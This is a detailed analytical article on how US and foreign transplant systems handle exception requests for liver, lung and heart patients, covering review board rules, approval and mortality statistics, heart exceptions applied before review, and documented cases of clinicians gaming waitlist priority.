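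Some programs responded to a denial by filing a new request instead of an appeal. Foutz counted 685 such requests under the national board, compared with 389 before, and 56% of them succeeded. An appeal goes back to the same five reviewers, while a new request is assigned at random. Some of these patients had presumably become sicker, or their programs had found better evidence. Even without such changes, a second, independently chosen panel would raise the overall chance of approval in the 60% example from 34% to 56%.

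Foutz does not break down approval rates by region, so Gish and colleagues' comparison cannot be repeated. The nearest substitute is the share of liver transplants that went to patients with exceptions for conditions other than liver cancer. Under the regional boards, this share ranged from 11% in Region 11 to 23% in Region 8. Under the national board, it ranged from 4% in Region 1 to 8% in Region 6, and Region 8 dropped to eighth place. The gap between regions narrowed, although the highest share was still twice the lowest.

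### Did stricter review cost lives?

Other changes around the same time make the national board's effect hard to determine. Exception scores became smaller the day the board began work, a new system for distributing livers by distance started in February 2020, and the pandemic followed a month later.

Among patients without exceptions, the rate of death or removal from the waiting list for being too sick barely changed, from 17.5 to 18.4 per 100 person-years. Among patients with exceptions for conditions other than liver cancer, it rose from 13.9 to 18.1, so they lost their earlier advantage over patients without exceptions. Their share of adult liver transplants fell from 12.3% to 4.2% in the same period.

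The results are more worrying for patients whose first request failed. Their rate of death or removal doubled after the change, from 10.0 per 100 person-years (18 events in 180 person-years) to 20.1 (64 in 318). Foutz calls the increase not statistically significant because the two confidence intervals overlap, but intervals can overlap even when a difference is significant. Comparing the rates directly gives a ratio of 2.0, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.2 to 3.4, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

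The national board may have been right to deny these patients despite the increase. The regional boards denied few requests, and the patients they turned down had a low risk of death. The national board denied many more, and those patients' risk was close to the 18.4 for people without exceptions. If their risk was no higher than that of other patients, they had a weak claim to priority.

That argument depends on the denied patients' calculated scores, which Foutz does not report. Among patients without exceptions, those with scores below 15 died or became too sick at a rate of 7.3, compared with 19.9 for those with scores of 15 to 28. If most of the denied patients had scores below 15, MELD badly underestimated their risk, and they were the patients exceptions are meant to help. Comparing denied patients with others at the same calculated score would resolve much of the question.

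### Should computers approve more liver cancer requests?

The liver cancer board still reviews many patients who fall outside the standard criteria. Between July 2022 and July 2024, it decided 4,179 first requests for 3,124 candidates, according to UPMC's account of a multicenter study. Reviewers approved 84% and denied 15%, and programs withdrew the other 1% after approval.

Denied patients tended to have more aggressive cancers. Their average AFP level at application was 44.9 nanograms per milliliter, compared with 15.5 for approved patients. Their tumors were only slightly more numerous (an average of 1.1 versus 1.0) and slightly larger (0.8 cm versus 0.6 cm). Scott Biggins, a coauthor who heads hepatology at UPMC and chairs the OPTN's liver committee, takes the results as evidence that automation has not gone too far, because people still screen out cases unsuitable for a deceased donor's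 liver. UPMC offers some of these patients living-donor transplants.

The averages suggest that reviewers were responding to the cancer. They are little help in judging whether reviewers were consistent, because two patients with identical tumors could have had different results without changing the averages much. They also don't show what happened to the patients afterward.

Because 84% of requests are approved, reviewers also spend most of their time on requests that succeed. In June 2025 the chair of the liver board's subcommittee asked whether the OPTN could automate approval for diagnoses that reviewers nearly always approve. One member suggested starting with liver cancer patients whose treatment has left no visible tumor (OPTN, 2025). A written rule would treat similar cases the same way and free reviewers for harder ones, but it would rely entirely on what a program reports about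 its own patient.

Biggins hopes that a more efficient process will encourage programs to submit requests more freely. That would help patients whose programs now hesitate to apply but disadvantage others on the list, so the OPTN would need to watch the number of exceptions as well as the speed of decisions.

### Lung exceptions, one component at a time

Lung programs used to ask for a particular priority or overall score. Since the composite allocation score took effect in March 2023, they have had to say which part of the score is inaccurate for the patient. *Revise Lung Review Board Guidelines, Guidance, and Policy for Continuous Distribution* (Swanner, 2022) lists four parts open to exceptions: urgency, expected survival after transplant, biology and access. Programs cannot ask for more placement efficiency points, because these depend on where the donor is.

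A program asks for a percentage of the points available for a component of the score. When the scoring system launched, urgency was worth up to 25 points, so a 10% request was for 2.5 points. That is a large award because most candidates have very few urgency points. The median in March 2023 was 0.3, compared with 19.8 for survival after transplant, according to OPTN's *Lung Review Board Meeting Summary* (2023).

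Programs also have to distinguish percentages from percentiles. The guidance suggests that some patients with pulmonary hypertension, or high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, should receive urgency and survival scores at the national 90th percentile. A program that instead requested 90% of the urgency points would be asking for 22.5, far more than the 90th-percentile score. To help reviewers notice such mistakes, the system shows them the patient's calculated score, the maximum for the component, the percentage requested and an anonymized clinical narrative.

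Splitting the score this way makes a request easier to judge. A reviewer can decide whether a patient is more likely to die within a year than the formula predicts, without also weighing blood type and expected survival. But programs still care about the total score. At a board meeting on the day the new score took effect, a member said that programs should not request points for one component merely to raise a patient's overall score, and the chair agreed.

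Members of the Lung Review Board come from 13 programs. The system sends each request to nine randomly chosen members, excluding anyone from the program that submitted it, and replaces reviewers who have not voted after three days. Voting closes within five days. A majority of the votes cast decides the case, and a tie counts as approval. First requests and appeals are both approved if nobody votes.

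This test is easier to pass than the one for livers. A request that 60% of potential reviewers would support has a 73% chance of winning a majority of nine votes, compared with a 34% chance of winning four out of five on the liver board. But if only one lung reviewer votes before the deadline and votes no, the request is denied. Two professional societies asked for a minimum number of votes to prevent this. The lung committee declined because reviewers were usually quick: the previous board had closed 313 cases between January 2021 and October 2022, taking about two days on average.

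After a denial, the program has seven days to appeal and can change its request in the appeal. The same reviewers hear the appeal if possible. If they refuse again, the program has another seven days to appeal to the lung committee, which must decide within 14 days. Committee members who already voted on the case as reviewers must abstain, under OPTN's *Revise Lung Review Board Guidelines, Guidance, and Policy for Continuous Distribution* (2022). A lung exception does not expire, whereas a liver program must show every 90 days that the patient still needs the exception.

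### A surge in lung requests and the blood-type correction

Requests rose sharply under the new score. *Lung Continuous Distribution One Year Monitoring Report* (Weiss and Hawkins, 2024) counted 307 registrations with at least one request in the score's first year, compared with 169 the year before. Patients with restrictive lung diseases, such as scarring of the lungs, accounted for about three-quarters of the increase, rising from 48 to 151.

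| Component | Approved | Denied | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 241 | 88 | 73% |
| Survival after transplant | 65 | 43 | 60% |
| Biology | 34 | 15 | 69% |
| Access | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| All | 342 | 156 | 69% |

Reviewers had approved a higher share of requests just before the launch, when they accepted 27 of 29 early ones. Programs with up to 34 candidates filed about 16 requests for every 100 people on their lists, while those with more than 70 filed about 9. The smaller programs may have had a larger share of unusual patients, or more time to spend on each application.

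The new score gave too few extra points to candidates with type O blood, a flaw that individual exceptions could not fix. These candidates can generally receive only type O lungs, which can go to patients of any blood type, so they face more competition. Transplants for type O candidates declined in the first three months, and on September 27, 2023 the OPTN changed the scale for everyone. Over the next five and a half months, the transplant rate for type O candidates returned to about its level under the old system.

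The number of requests also fell around this time. Programs filed 83 in the first month of the new score and 38 in the fourth. The monthly total rose to 59 just before the correction, then fell to between 23 and 31 from October onward. Programs may have been using exceptions to compensate for the faulty blood-type points and stopped when the correction made this unnecessary.

The breakdown by component only weakly supports this explanation. Blood type belongs to the biology component, which accounted for 49 of the year's 498 requests. Of the 59 requests in the busy month before the correction, 5 concerned biology, 34 urgency and 20 survival after transplant. Programs may have sought urgency points for type O patients because any points would help them, a practice the board had discouraged in March. But Weiss and Hawkins do not give the patients' blood types, and one would also expect an initial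 rush of requests and then a decline as programs get used to a new system.

Waitlist outcomes give little reason to think that lung reviewers were too strict. Waitlist mortality fell by 29% in the first year, and of the 159 candidates who died or became too sick for a transplant, only 2 had a request denied, while 9 had one approved. These numbers are too small to show how accurate the decisions were.

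### Clinicians judging their colleagues' requests

Only people who treat these patients are likely to know whether a particular complication is as dangerous as a program claims, and even transplant specialists often lack the relevant experience. The OPTN's pediatric committee worried that adult lung doctors would outvote pediatric ones on children's cases and suggested a separate board. The lung committee estimated that only 8 to 10 programs had recent experience with children under 12. Because reviewers cannot vote on their own program's cases, a separate board might have had only one or two people available. The lung committee instead reserved at least 4 of the 13 places on the shared board for such programs and gave their members priority for pediatric cases.

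Reviewers' expertise also creates a conflict of interest, because they work for programs that submit their own requests. On a small regional board, a member might approve a neighboring program's request in the hope of similar treatment later, or deny it because that program's patient could take a liver that would otherwise go to the member's own hospital. Large differences between regions could arise if these incentives led some boards to favor approval and others denial, but differences in medical opinion could also produce them.

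A national pool with random assignment weakens both motives, because a reviewer is less likely to expect a favor from, or lose an organ to, a program across the country. The rise in liver denials after 2019 is consistent with regional reviewers having been lenient with one another. But the OPTN introduced new guidance and a new voting procedure at the same time, so it is unclear how much distance contributed to the rise. For adult hearts, the OPTN keeps regional boards but sends each region's requests to a different region, according to OPTN's *Review boards*.

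Britain has only seven liver centers, so reviewers tend to know one another. Its national appeals panel, set up in 2011, considers patients who fall outside the normal criteria for joining the waiting list. Each center has one vote, except the one making the appeal, and approval requires four votes. *The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation* reports that nearly nine in ten appeals succeeded over about a decade. Five years after transplant, 90% of these patients' new livers were still working, while nationally about 83% of patients with standard indications were alive. The panel evidently chose patients who did well, but these results do not show whether others on the list needed the livers more.

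None of these boards has a representative for the patients that an exception would push down the list. A US liver program can send an advocate to the Appeals Review Team, but the programs treating those other patients are not invited. Their interests enter the review only through the instruction to compare the candidate with others who have the same score. Ties and missed deadlines on the lung board also favor the applicant. Swanner explains that the committee did not want slow or evenly divided reviewers to disadvantage a candidate. But a default approval passes that disadvantage to someone else on the list. This is rare on the liver board, where only 8 of about 10,600 reviewed requests succeeded because time ran out.

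## Heart exceptions that take effect before anyone reviews them

An adult heart patient in the United States moves up the list as soon as the transplant program files an exception request. Reviewers vote afterward, and by then the patient may already have a new heart. In the three years after a 2018 reform that aimed to reduce exceptions, about a third of adult recipients were listed under an exception when they received their hearts.

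### From three urgency levels to six

Until October 2018, US adults waiting for a heart were assigned to one of three levels, 1A, 1B or 2. The OPTN replaced these with the current six to sort patients better by medical urgency, according to its *Guidance and Policy Addressing Adult Heart Allocation*.

*Use of exception status listing and related outcomes*, by Golbus, Ahn and colleagues, describes several other parts of the reform. To place a patient in the highest levels, programs now had to report measurements of how badly the heart was pumping. They also had to renew most patients' statuses at fixed intervals. Patients with certain rarer diseases of the heart muscle, who had often needed exceptions, gained a standard place in status 4. Policymakers expected fewer exception requests because the levels were finer and the criteria left out fewer patients.

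Instead, exception requests became much more common. Golbus and colleagues compared 9,624 patients who joined the list in the three years before the reform with 9,589 who joined in the three years after. The share listed by exception from the start rose from 3.4% to 17.8%. Among patients who received a heart, the share with an exception at transplant rose from 10.0% to 32.3%, and almost two-thirds of those recipients were in status 2. The trend has continued, and by July 2025 exceptions accounted for more than 60% of adult status 1 assignments and more than half of status 2 assignments, according to figures OPTN (2025) gave its heart committee.

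The growth does not seem to come simply from programs requesting exceptions for healthier patients. Golbus and colleagues found that exception patients after the reform had weaker hearts than exception patients before it, and more of them depended on intravenous drugs or temporary pumps. Some patients who would once have qualified for 1A may have needed exceptions because the entry criteria became stricter. The reform also gave relatively low priority to patients with an implanted heart pump, and more of the recipients with exceptions had one after 2018.

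### The path of one request

When requesting an exception, the program argues that its patient is as likely to die waiting, and as likely to benefit from a transplant, as patients at the higher status. OPTN's *Amend Status Extension Requirements in Adult Heart Allocation Policy* confirms that review happens after the exception takes effect. Ahn and colleagues describe the steps in *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*.

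When a program asks to move a status 4 patient to status 2, the patient moves that same day, and any match run that evening uses the new status. The form typically takes three days to reach the review board. One board member then has three days to vote, and if that member doesn't respond, an alternate has four more. The other members then vote, a majority decides, and the chair breaks any tie. If both the first member and the alternate use all their time, the full board starts voting about ten days after the program filed the request. A status 1 exception lasts only seven days before the program must ask for an extension, so a slow review can take longer than the exception lasts.

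After a denial, the program can let the patient drop to the status the standard criteria allow, or it can appeal, first to the same board and then to the OPTN's heart committee. The patient keeps the requested status until the appeals end. Golbus and colleagues studied what happened after 184 denials of first requests. Only 42% of the patients moved to a less urgent or inactive status, while 26% kept their status because the program filed a new request, and 23% received a heart while still at the status the board had refused.

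Heart exceptions are reviewed by a regional review board from outside the patient's region. Until 2018, the patient's own region decided the case. The reform changed this because programs in the same region compete for the same hearts. The OPTN's current description of its review boards is consistent with the account by Golbus and colleagues.

These boards differ much less in their approval rates than the old regional liver boards did. Approval rates for heart requests range only from 94.5% to 97.9% by region. Transplant programs differ more in how often they request exceptions. Ahn and colleagues found that programs requested them for anywhere from none to all of their patients, with a median of 26%.

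If a patient receives a heart through an exception request that the board later denies, the case goes to the heart committee. That committee may pass it to the OPTN's membership committee, which can put a program on probation. No public data show whether this has ever happened.

### Transplants before the form arrives

Between October 2018 and May 2025, 30,369 adults joined the heart list, and programs filed at least one exception request for 11,508 of them. Ahn and colleagues examined 32,714 requests for these patients, including extensions, and found that boards approved 96.9%. They then compared the date each patient gained the higher status with the date the board received the form.

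Of the 11,508 patients, 3,007 (26.1%) received a heart in between, and the number of these transplants grew over the period. The 3,007 figure understates how many patients get a heart before a decision, because the registry does not record when boards vote. When the researchers assumed that boards voted three days after the form arrived, the total rose to 4,995 (43%).

Boards later approved the requests of 2,833 of the 3,007 patients and denied those of the other 174. Of the 86 denied patients who received a heart in status 2, the researchers estimated that 43 would otherwise have been in status 4 and 24 in status 6, the lowest level. Of the 74 in status 1, 48 would otherwise have been in status 2, just one level lower.

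To find out who lost priority, Ahn and colleagues took the match runs for 163 of the 174 hearts and moved each recipient down to the estimated status. In total, 11,374 other candidates would then have ranked ahead of the recipients, an average of about 70 per heart. The researchers put each recipient at the top of the lower group, which keeps the count down. But some recipients may have met standard criteria that the data don't capture, such as a dangerous heart rhythm, and their programs might have ordered new tests had they known the exception would fail. In those cases the estimated status is too low, which makes the count too high. A patient could also appear on several match runs, so the number of different people may be smaller.

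The 11,374 figure counts bypassed candidates, not deaths, and each heart could have gone to only one of the 70 or so people ahead of its recipient. Within six weeks, 3,898 of the bypassed candidates (34%) had received another heart, while 163 (1.4%) had died or left the list because their condition had worsened. The number of hearts was also 163, but this is a coincidence. Using a method that treats a transplant as a competing outcome, the researchers estimated the six-week risk of death or removal at 1.5%.

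By a rough calculation, if each of the 163 hearts had gone to a bypassed candidate with average risk, two or three of those candidates would have avoided death or removal within the six weeks. The true figure could be higher, because a heart normally goes to someone near the top of the list, where patients are sicker, or lower, because the patients who received the hearts would have had to keep waiting. The estimate excludes deaths after six weeks. The clearer harm is that, in most of these cases, a patient with a stronger claim under the rules lost a heart to someone whose priority the board would not endorse.

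### Do exceptions go to the right patients?

If exceptions work as intended, patients with the same status should face similar risk, whether they qualified through the standard criteria or an exception. Researchers have tested this using both each patient's predicted risk and actual deaths.

The prediction comes from the US candidate risk score, or US-CRS, which estimates how likely a patient is to die within six weeks without a transplant. It combines blood tests, including measures of liver function, kidney function and heart strain, with information on certain mechanical supports. Scores run from 1 to 50, and patients who score 40 or more are in roughly the top fifth of candidates by predicted risk. The OPTN does not use the score to allocate hearts.

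Fatma, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution*, calculated US-CRS scores for patients who joined the list from 2019 to 2022. In status 1, 33% of the 178 patients with exceptions scored below 40, compared with 2% of the 163 without. In status 2, 41% of the 1,115 patients with exceptions scored below 40, compared with 19% of the 687 without. About one in ten patients with exceptions in each status scored below 20.

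Coemans, Musunuru and colleagues (2023), in *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They followed 17,116 patients and compared how often those in each group died or left the list because they were too sick or medically unsuitable. The table shows these rates as multiples of the status 6 rate, beside the median risk scores from Fatma and colleagues.

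| Status | Death rate, standard criteria | Death rate, exception | Median risk score, standard criteria | Median risk score, exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5 | 31.5 | 50 | 45 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 46 | 42 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 26 | 38 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 19 | 36 |

The two studies, which have two authors in common, both find that exception patients are in less danger than standard patients in statuses 1 and 2, and in more danger in statuses 3 and 4. Coemans and colleagues call the exceptions roughly appropriate because status 1 exception patients still died at three times the rate of standard status 2 patients. Moving the whole group down a level would have been a worse fit. But an average can look right even if many patients are misplaced, and the spread of scores in Fatma and colleagues suggests that many are.

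The status 1 comparison is hard to trust because the data on mechanical support may be incomplete. Of the status 1 patients without exceptions, 72% were on ECMO and another 20% had temporary pumps supporting both sides of the heart. The risk score takes both kinds of support into account. Fatma and colleagues' newer study recorded ECMO for only 5% of the exception patients, but Coemans and colleagues found that 54% of patients first listed in status 1 by exception were on ECMO. The latter group excludes patients who moved up to status 1 later, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If the newer study's scores are missing some of this support, they understate how sick the exception patients were.

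The status 2 result is more reliable because very few status 2 patients are on ECMO and the score does not factor in balloon pumps, which many of them have. More than half of all exception requests are for status 2, so this comparison also affects the most people.

Observed deaths are hard to interpret because heart patients near the top of the list don't wait long. Coemans and colleagues cite a median time to transplant of 5 days for status 1 exceptions and 13 days for status 2. A death rate covers only the time patients spend on the list, so if surgeons transplant the sickest exception patients first, those who remain will look healthier than the original group. Coemans and colleagues also point out that patients who received hearts on requests later denied still count as exceptions, which could lower the group's death rate.

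Speed alone probably isn't the explanation, since exception and standard patients in the top two statuses received hearts at almost identical rates in the same study. For status 1, Golbus and colleagues suggest that exception patients may be less sick, or that ECMO may expose standard patients to more complications. Estimates for status 2 vary widely. Golbus and colleagues found a death rate 13% lower among exception patients, which was not statistically significant. Coemans and colleagues found it 24% lower, and a study by Johnson and colleagues, cited by Fatma and colleagues, found it 61% lower.

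The risk score avoids the problem of short waits because it uses a patient's condition at the time of the request. However, it is only moderately accurate. Its c-statistic was 0.68 for exception patients in the top two statuses, compared with 0.87 for MELD 3.0 in liver patients. Fatma and colleagues did not test it separately on patients with some conditions that often lead to exceptions, such as stiff or thickened heart muscle.

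A denial is not a reliable sign of low risk either. Ahn and colleagues found that patients who received hearts on requests that boards later denied had median risk scores at listing of 43 in status 1 and 40 in status 2. Those scores are only two points below the medians for exception patients in general, nearly all of whom had approval. Either the boards were considering factors the score leaves out, or they were not separating high-risk from low-risk patients very well.

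Some requests are for patients who wait longer at any given status because they can accept fewer hearts, such as those who have type O blood, are very large or have many antibodies. An exception moves them up by treating them as more urgent than they are. Fatma and colleagues would instead give these patients separate points, as the lung score does.

They also propose a simpler change that would keep the six levels but rank standard status 1 patients first, followed by status 1 exceptions, standard status 2 patients, and status 2 exceptions. The death rates in the table decline in that order. The same rule would be a mistake in statuses 3 and 4, where exception patients are sicker than standard patients.

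### Should the board vote before the patient moves up?

The OPTN's reasons for letting exceptions take effect immediately are not well documented. Ahn and colleagues suspect the aim was to protect patients who might deteriorate while a board deliberated. Half of the status 1 exception patients who get a heart receive it within about five days, and a review under the present deadlines can take twice as long. If exceptions had to wait for approval, a patient whose exception was justified could die before reviewers agreed to it.

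Ahn and colleagues reply that few patients die during this period, since only 124 of the 11,508 (1.1%) died or became too sick for a transplant before the board received the form. But all 11,508 already had the higher status, and more than a quarter of them received a heart in the meantime. Under prior review they would have waited at their old status, so the figure understates the risk they would have faced.

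If each of the 2,833 patients who received a heart before the board approved their request had waited three more days, with a 1.1% chance of dying or becoming too sick for a transplant in that time, roughly 31 more of them would have died or become too sick over six and a half years. The net loss would be smaller, because the hearts would have gone to other patients in the meantime and saved some of them.

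The argument for prior review is that a denial can't reverse a transplant that has already taken place. The program then faces only possible discipline, and only if the committees act, so it risks little by filing a weak request.

Reviewing heart exceptions before they take effect would not change much by itself. Boards eventually approved exceptions for 94% of the patients who received hearts before the form arrived, so almost all of those patients would have kept their priority unless reviewers also became stricter. Reviewers might become stricter if they voted early enough to affect the transplant. The national liver board, which votes before exceptions take effect, denied 17% of the requests it reviewed in its early years, though it also has different guidance and a stricter voting rule.

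The OPTN could limit the danger by letting status 1 exceptions take effect immediately and requiring a vote first for the other levels. The delay would then fall mainly on status 2 patients, who wait longer for a heart anyway. The vote requirement would have applied to 100 of the 174 transplants performed under requests that were later denied, including the jumps from status 6 to status 2. It would also give programs a reason to request status 1 instead, so the boards would need to watch those requests more closely.

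Much of the present delay also comes from transit, as the form takes a median of three days to reach a reviewer. The liver and lung boards typically take two to four days to decide. If forms reached the heart boards immediately, reviewing exceptions before they take effect might take little longer than transit does now.

Fatma and colleagues would show reviewers the risk score so that a low score beside a request for status 1 prompts a closer look, but they advise against making it a cutoff. France has gone further. Since 2018, it has ranked most heart patients by a risk score based on blood tests and ECMO use, with extra points for a small number of exceptions.

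### Plans for a national adult heart board

In July 2025, after HRSA paused work on a composite score for hearts, the OPTN's heart committee discussed creating a national review board for adults, modeled on the one for children, and reviewing exceptions before they take effect. Members expected resistance from programs used to current practice, and the committee made no decision that month.

In August the members agreed that the system was under strain, citing inconsistent decisions, poorly trained reviewers and a lack of consequences for misuse, according to OPTN (2025). They said long waits were leading programs to request exceptions for patients who might not meet the formal criteria. They considered a national board, limits on how long a patient could hold an exception, a stricter voting threshold and a form with set data fields. Programs now argue their case in free text, which makes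 requests hard to compare.

The committee chose exceptions as one of its two new projects in September. OPTN (2025) records broad agreement that key parts of the guidance should become binding policy. Members also debated whether to combine prior and retrospective review, and whether clear-cut cases could skip the board.

Workload could be an obstacle. According to figures the committee saw, heart boards process 800 to 3,900 forms a month, most of them for exceptions. Ahn and colleagues' total works out to about 410 exception requests a month, close to the caseload of the national liver board in its first years. It is unclear why the counts differ so much. The committee would need to know before deciding how many reviewers to recruit, and it asked for more detailed data. Members expected requests to rise for a time after September 17, 2025, when stricter criteria for status 2 patients on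 temporary pumps took effect.

The children's board offers some evidence that centralizing review helps. A 2025 study by Wright and colleagues, cited by Ahn and colleagues, found that transplant centers differed less in their use of exceptions for status 1A, the most urgent level for children, after the board began work. Committee members also value that its reviewers can see a case's full history, which reviewers on the adult boards largely cannot. More uniform use of exceptions makes the system fairer between hospitals, but it does not show that the exceptions went to the children in most danger. Adult boards already approve requests at similar rates, so a national adult board might have less inconsistency to remove.

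A shortage of some heart pumps in 2025 shows why the children's system needs exceptions. Children on these pumps can qualify for status 1A, so in June the OPTN changed its guidance to let programs seek 1A exceptions for children who needed a pump but couldn't get one. The committee kept the change that September because the shortage had continued.

The adult project, by then named "Modify Heart Exception Policy and Change Heart Review Board Processes," was still in planning in December 2025, according to the agenda in OPTN's *Heart Transplantation Committee* (2025). In January 2026 the OPTN's executive committee moved three other projects into development, two on livers and abdominal organs and one on blood typing. The minutes in OPTN (2026) record no decision on the heart project. HRSA had temporarily taken over support for the committees while it changed contractors, and meetings could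 resume according to urgency and the board's priorities. Ahn and colleagues (June 2026) and Fatma and colleagues (October 2026) still describe regional boards as reviewing adult heart exceptions.

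## How clinicians change the data the score reads

A transplant program can also change a patient's position without filing an exception request, through the treatments it chooses and the data it enters.

### Treatment, gaming and false records

A doctor might put a balloon pump in the aorta of a heart patient whose blood pressure is falling, to keep the patient alive. The pump also moves the patient up to status 2, as the rules intend. Another doctor might put the same pump in a patient who is stable on medication, because status 2 patients get hearts sooner. A third might report a pump that the patient never had.

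Gaming means changing treatment, data or requests to raise a patient's priority when the patient's condition does not call for it. Inserting a pump to gain priority is gaming, and so is reporting a pump that doesn't exist. OPTN's ethics white paper, *Manipulation of the Organ Allocation System Waitlist Priority* (2018), covers only real treatment that is not medically required and that a doctor starts, continues or steps up "for the sole purpose" of raising a patient's priority. It excludes bribery and false reporting because they already break federal law or network policy.

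The word "sole" makes this definition narrow. A cardiologist may have good medical reasons both to keep a patient in the hospital on a low dose of a heart-stimulating drug and to send the patient home. If the cardiologist chooses the drug because of its effect on priority, the treatment still has a medical purpose. The white paper quotes an article by heart specialists, which says that all experienced physicians recognize this influence.

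Registry data can rarely show whether a doctor chose a treatment for medical reasons or to raise the patient's priority. The national registry records the device, the date and some measurements, but not why the doctor chose the device or what the doctor would have done if it earned no priority. Researchers can only look for patterns across many patients, such as a treatment that becomes more common when a rule starts to reward it. Such a pattern can show that priority influenced treatment, but it can't identify which patients were affected.

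A false record is easier to prove, because an auditor can compare what the program reported with the hospital's chart. Nobody knows how common any of this is, and the OPTN wrote in 2018 that no study had measured it.

### Intensive care and US livers before 2002

Until March 2002, a liver patient in intensive care ranked ahead of every local patient outside it. Federal and state authorities alleged that in the mid-to-late 1990s three Chicago hospitals had falsely reported patients as critically ill and placed them in intensive care to move them to the top of the list. At the University of Illinois, according to press reports, some of these patients spent weekends at home, one performed as a clown at a blood drive, and another was having dinner in a restaurant when a liver became available. The authorities also alleged that one patient on the list was not eligible for a transplant.

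A transplant surgeon at the University of Illinois had alerted the government through a whistleblower lawsuit. The hospitals denied wrongdoing but paid penalties, including $2 million from the university.

Snyder, in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (2010), tested whether the problem went beyond Chicago. The switch to MELD immediately ended the reward for intensive care, so Snyder compared the 5,221 liver transplants in the year before the switch with the 5,368 in the year after. The share of recipients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4% to 13.4%, even though the average MELD score at transplant rose from 18.3 to 20.0.

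That drop does not prove gaming on its own. Intensive care patients had lost their priority advantage, so fewer of them would have received livers even if every admission had been honest. Liver cancer patients also gained extra priority at about the same time, which more than doubled their share of transplants. If almost none of them were in intensive care, this change alone could explain three or four percentage points of the eleven-point drop.

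Snyder's stronger evidence is a comparison of areas with one transplant center and areas with several. About three-quarters of livers stayed in the area where the OPO recovered them, so a center with no local rival had little to gain from moving its patients up the waiting list.

| | Areas with one center | Areas with several centers |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients from intensive care, year before MELD | 13.8% | 26.8% |
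| Recipients from intensive care, year after | 10.4% | 14.1% |
| Average MELD of those recipients, year before | 29.4 | 26.0 |
| Average MELD of those recipients, year after | 30.7 | 31.3 |

Before the change, centers with local rivals transplanted twice as large a share of their patients from intensive care as centers without them, and their intensive care patients were less sick. Afterward, most of the difference in intensive care use disappeared, and so did the difference in sickness. The result for intensive care use held in every version of Snyder's analysis, but the result for sickness lost statistical significance in one version with more controls.

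Snyder found no sign that this gaming had diverted livers from the sickest patients. Suppose one center has patients with scores of 30 and 20, and its rival has patients with scores of 28 and 18. If both centers put their sicker patient in intensive care, the order is still 30, 28, 20, 18. The average score at transplant would then barely change when the gaming stopped, and Snyder found no larger rise in areas with several centers than elsewhere. Some patients may still have lost a liver to someone healthier, as the Chicago allegations suggest, even if the average barely changed. Needless intensive care also costs money and exposes patients to complications.

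### Balloon pumps and US hearts after 2018

Heart programs had a similar incentive well before the 2018 reform. The top priority level then, status 1A, was meant for patients expected to live less than a week, but patients qualified largely through their treatment. One qualifying treatment combined a catheter in the artery to the lungs with a continuous infusion of heart-stimulating drugs. OPTN cites editorials reporting that the use of these catheters rose quickly once they counted toward priority, although their complications normally rule out routine use. Some status 1A patients waited 6 to 12 months. Damage to blood vessels, presumably from overuse of the catheters, became a major justification for 1A exceptions.

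The reform made balloon pumps a standard route to status 2. *Use of mechanical circulatory support and survival* compares people who received a heart and no other organ between 2015 and 2021, 9,320 of them under the old rules and 7,376 under the new ones. Some had more than one kind of circulatory support.

| Support before transplant | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon pump | 7% | 28% |
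| ECMO | 1% | 5% |
| Impella, a small pump inserted through an artery | 1% | 5% |
| Other temporary pump for the left side of the heart | 3% | 7% |
| Long-term implanted pump for the left side | 49% | 30% |
| No mechanical support | 41% | 33% |

By 2024, about half of heart transplant patients had a balloon pump or an Impella, according to *An explainable machine learning approach using contemporary UNOS data*.

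Part of this increase would have happened even if doctors had not changed any treatments, because the new rules ranked patients with temporary pumps higher and more of the hearts went to them. *The Impact of the New Heart Allocation Policy* (Chung, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by comparing patients as they joined the list, 1,606 in the winter and early spring before the reform and 1,567 in the same months afterward. The share listed with a balloon pump rose by 4 percentage points and the share with an exception request by 12, while the share on low-dose heart-stimulating drugs fell by 18.

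Chung and colleagues also sorted the earlier patients into the new statuses, using their diagnoses, treatments and heart measurements. The share of patients listed in status 2 after the reform was 14 percentage points higher than predicted from this sorting. Their figures exclude any patient who received a pump after joining the list, so they probably understate the change in treatment.

The best evidence that priority influenced treatment comes from comparing transplant centers with hospitals that had nothing to gain from raising a patient's priority. *Use of Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support for Management of Cardiogenic Shock* covers patients with heart failure whose hearts could no longer supply their organs with enough blood. After the reform, the share who received mechanical support rose from 25% to 43% at transplant centers but did not change at other hospitals. If doctors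 had simply come to think better of these devices, both groups of hospitals should have used them more.

The additional pumps may still be medically justified. A balloon pump is temporary, so it makes more sense for a patient who is likely to get a heart within weeks than for one who may wait many months. By shortening the wait for patients with pumps, the reform strengthened the medical case for using them. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, a review of the reform's effects, adds that surgeons can insert the pump through an artery near the shoulder, which lets patients walk and exercise while they wait.

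The increase is harder to defend for patients whom such devices do not generally help. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy*, a registry study of people with stiff, thickened or congenitally abnormal hearts, found that most joined the list in status 4 but tended to be in status 2 at transplant. They seem to have moved up because they received balloon pumps, rather than through the exceptions available for their conditions. Their short-term results after transplant were no worse than before the new policy. Their doctors may have been correcting a ranking that underrated these patients, but they did so with an invasive device and without making the case to a review board.

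Comparing transplant programs that treat similar patients would help show how much pump use reflects medical need. Programs differ in how often they request exceptions, the other route to a higher status.

The incentive can also lead doctors to withhold treatment. A long-term implanted pump may be the better device for a patient facing a long wait, but it now gives the patient lower priority than a temporary one. The share of recipients with a long-term pump fell from 49% to 30%, but the registry can't show how many of the recipients without one would have been better off with it.

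Falling death rates also can't show that the new ranking is accurate. *A Comprehensive Review of the 2018 United Network for Organ Sharing* reports that deaths among the most urgent candidates fell from 139 to 114 per 100 patient-years. Faster transplants for the sickest patients would lower the death rate, but so would moving healthier patients into the top group.

### False dialysis reports in Germany

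German liver programs gamed MELD by reporting dialysis that patients had not had. Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, which would make a patient with failing kidneys look healthier, so the formula assigned a creatinine of 4.0 to anyone who had dialysis twice in the past week. For the patient in the earlier worked example, whose actual creatinine was 1.5, a false report of dialysis would have raised the score from 21 to 30.

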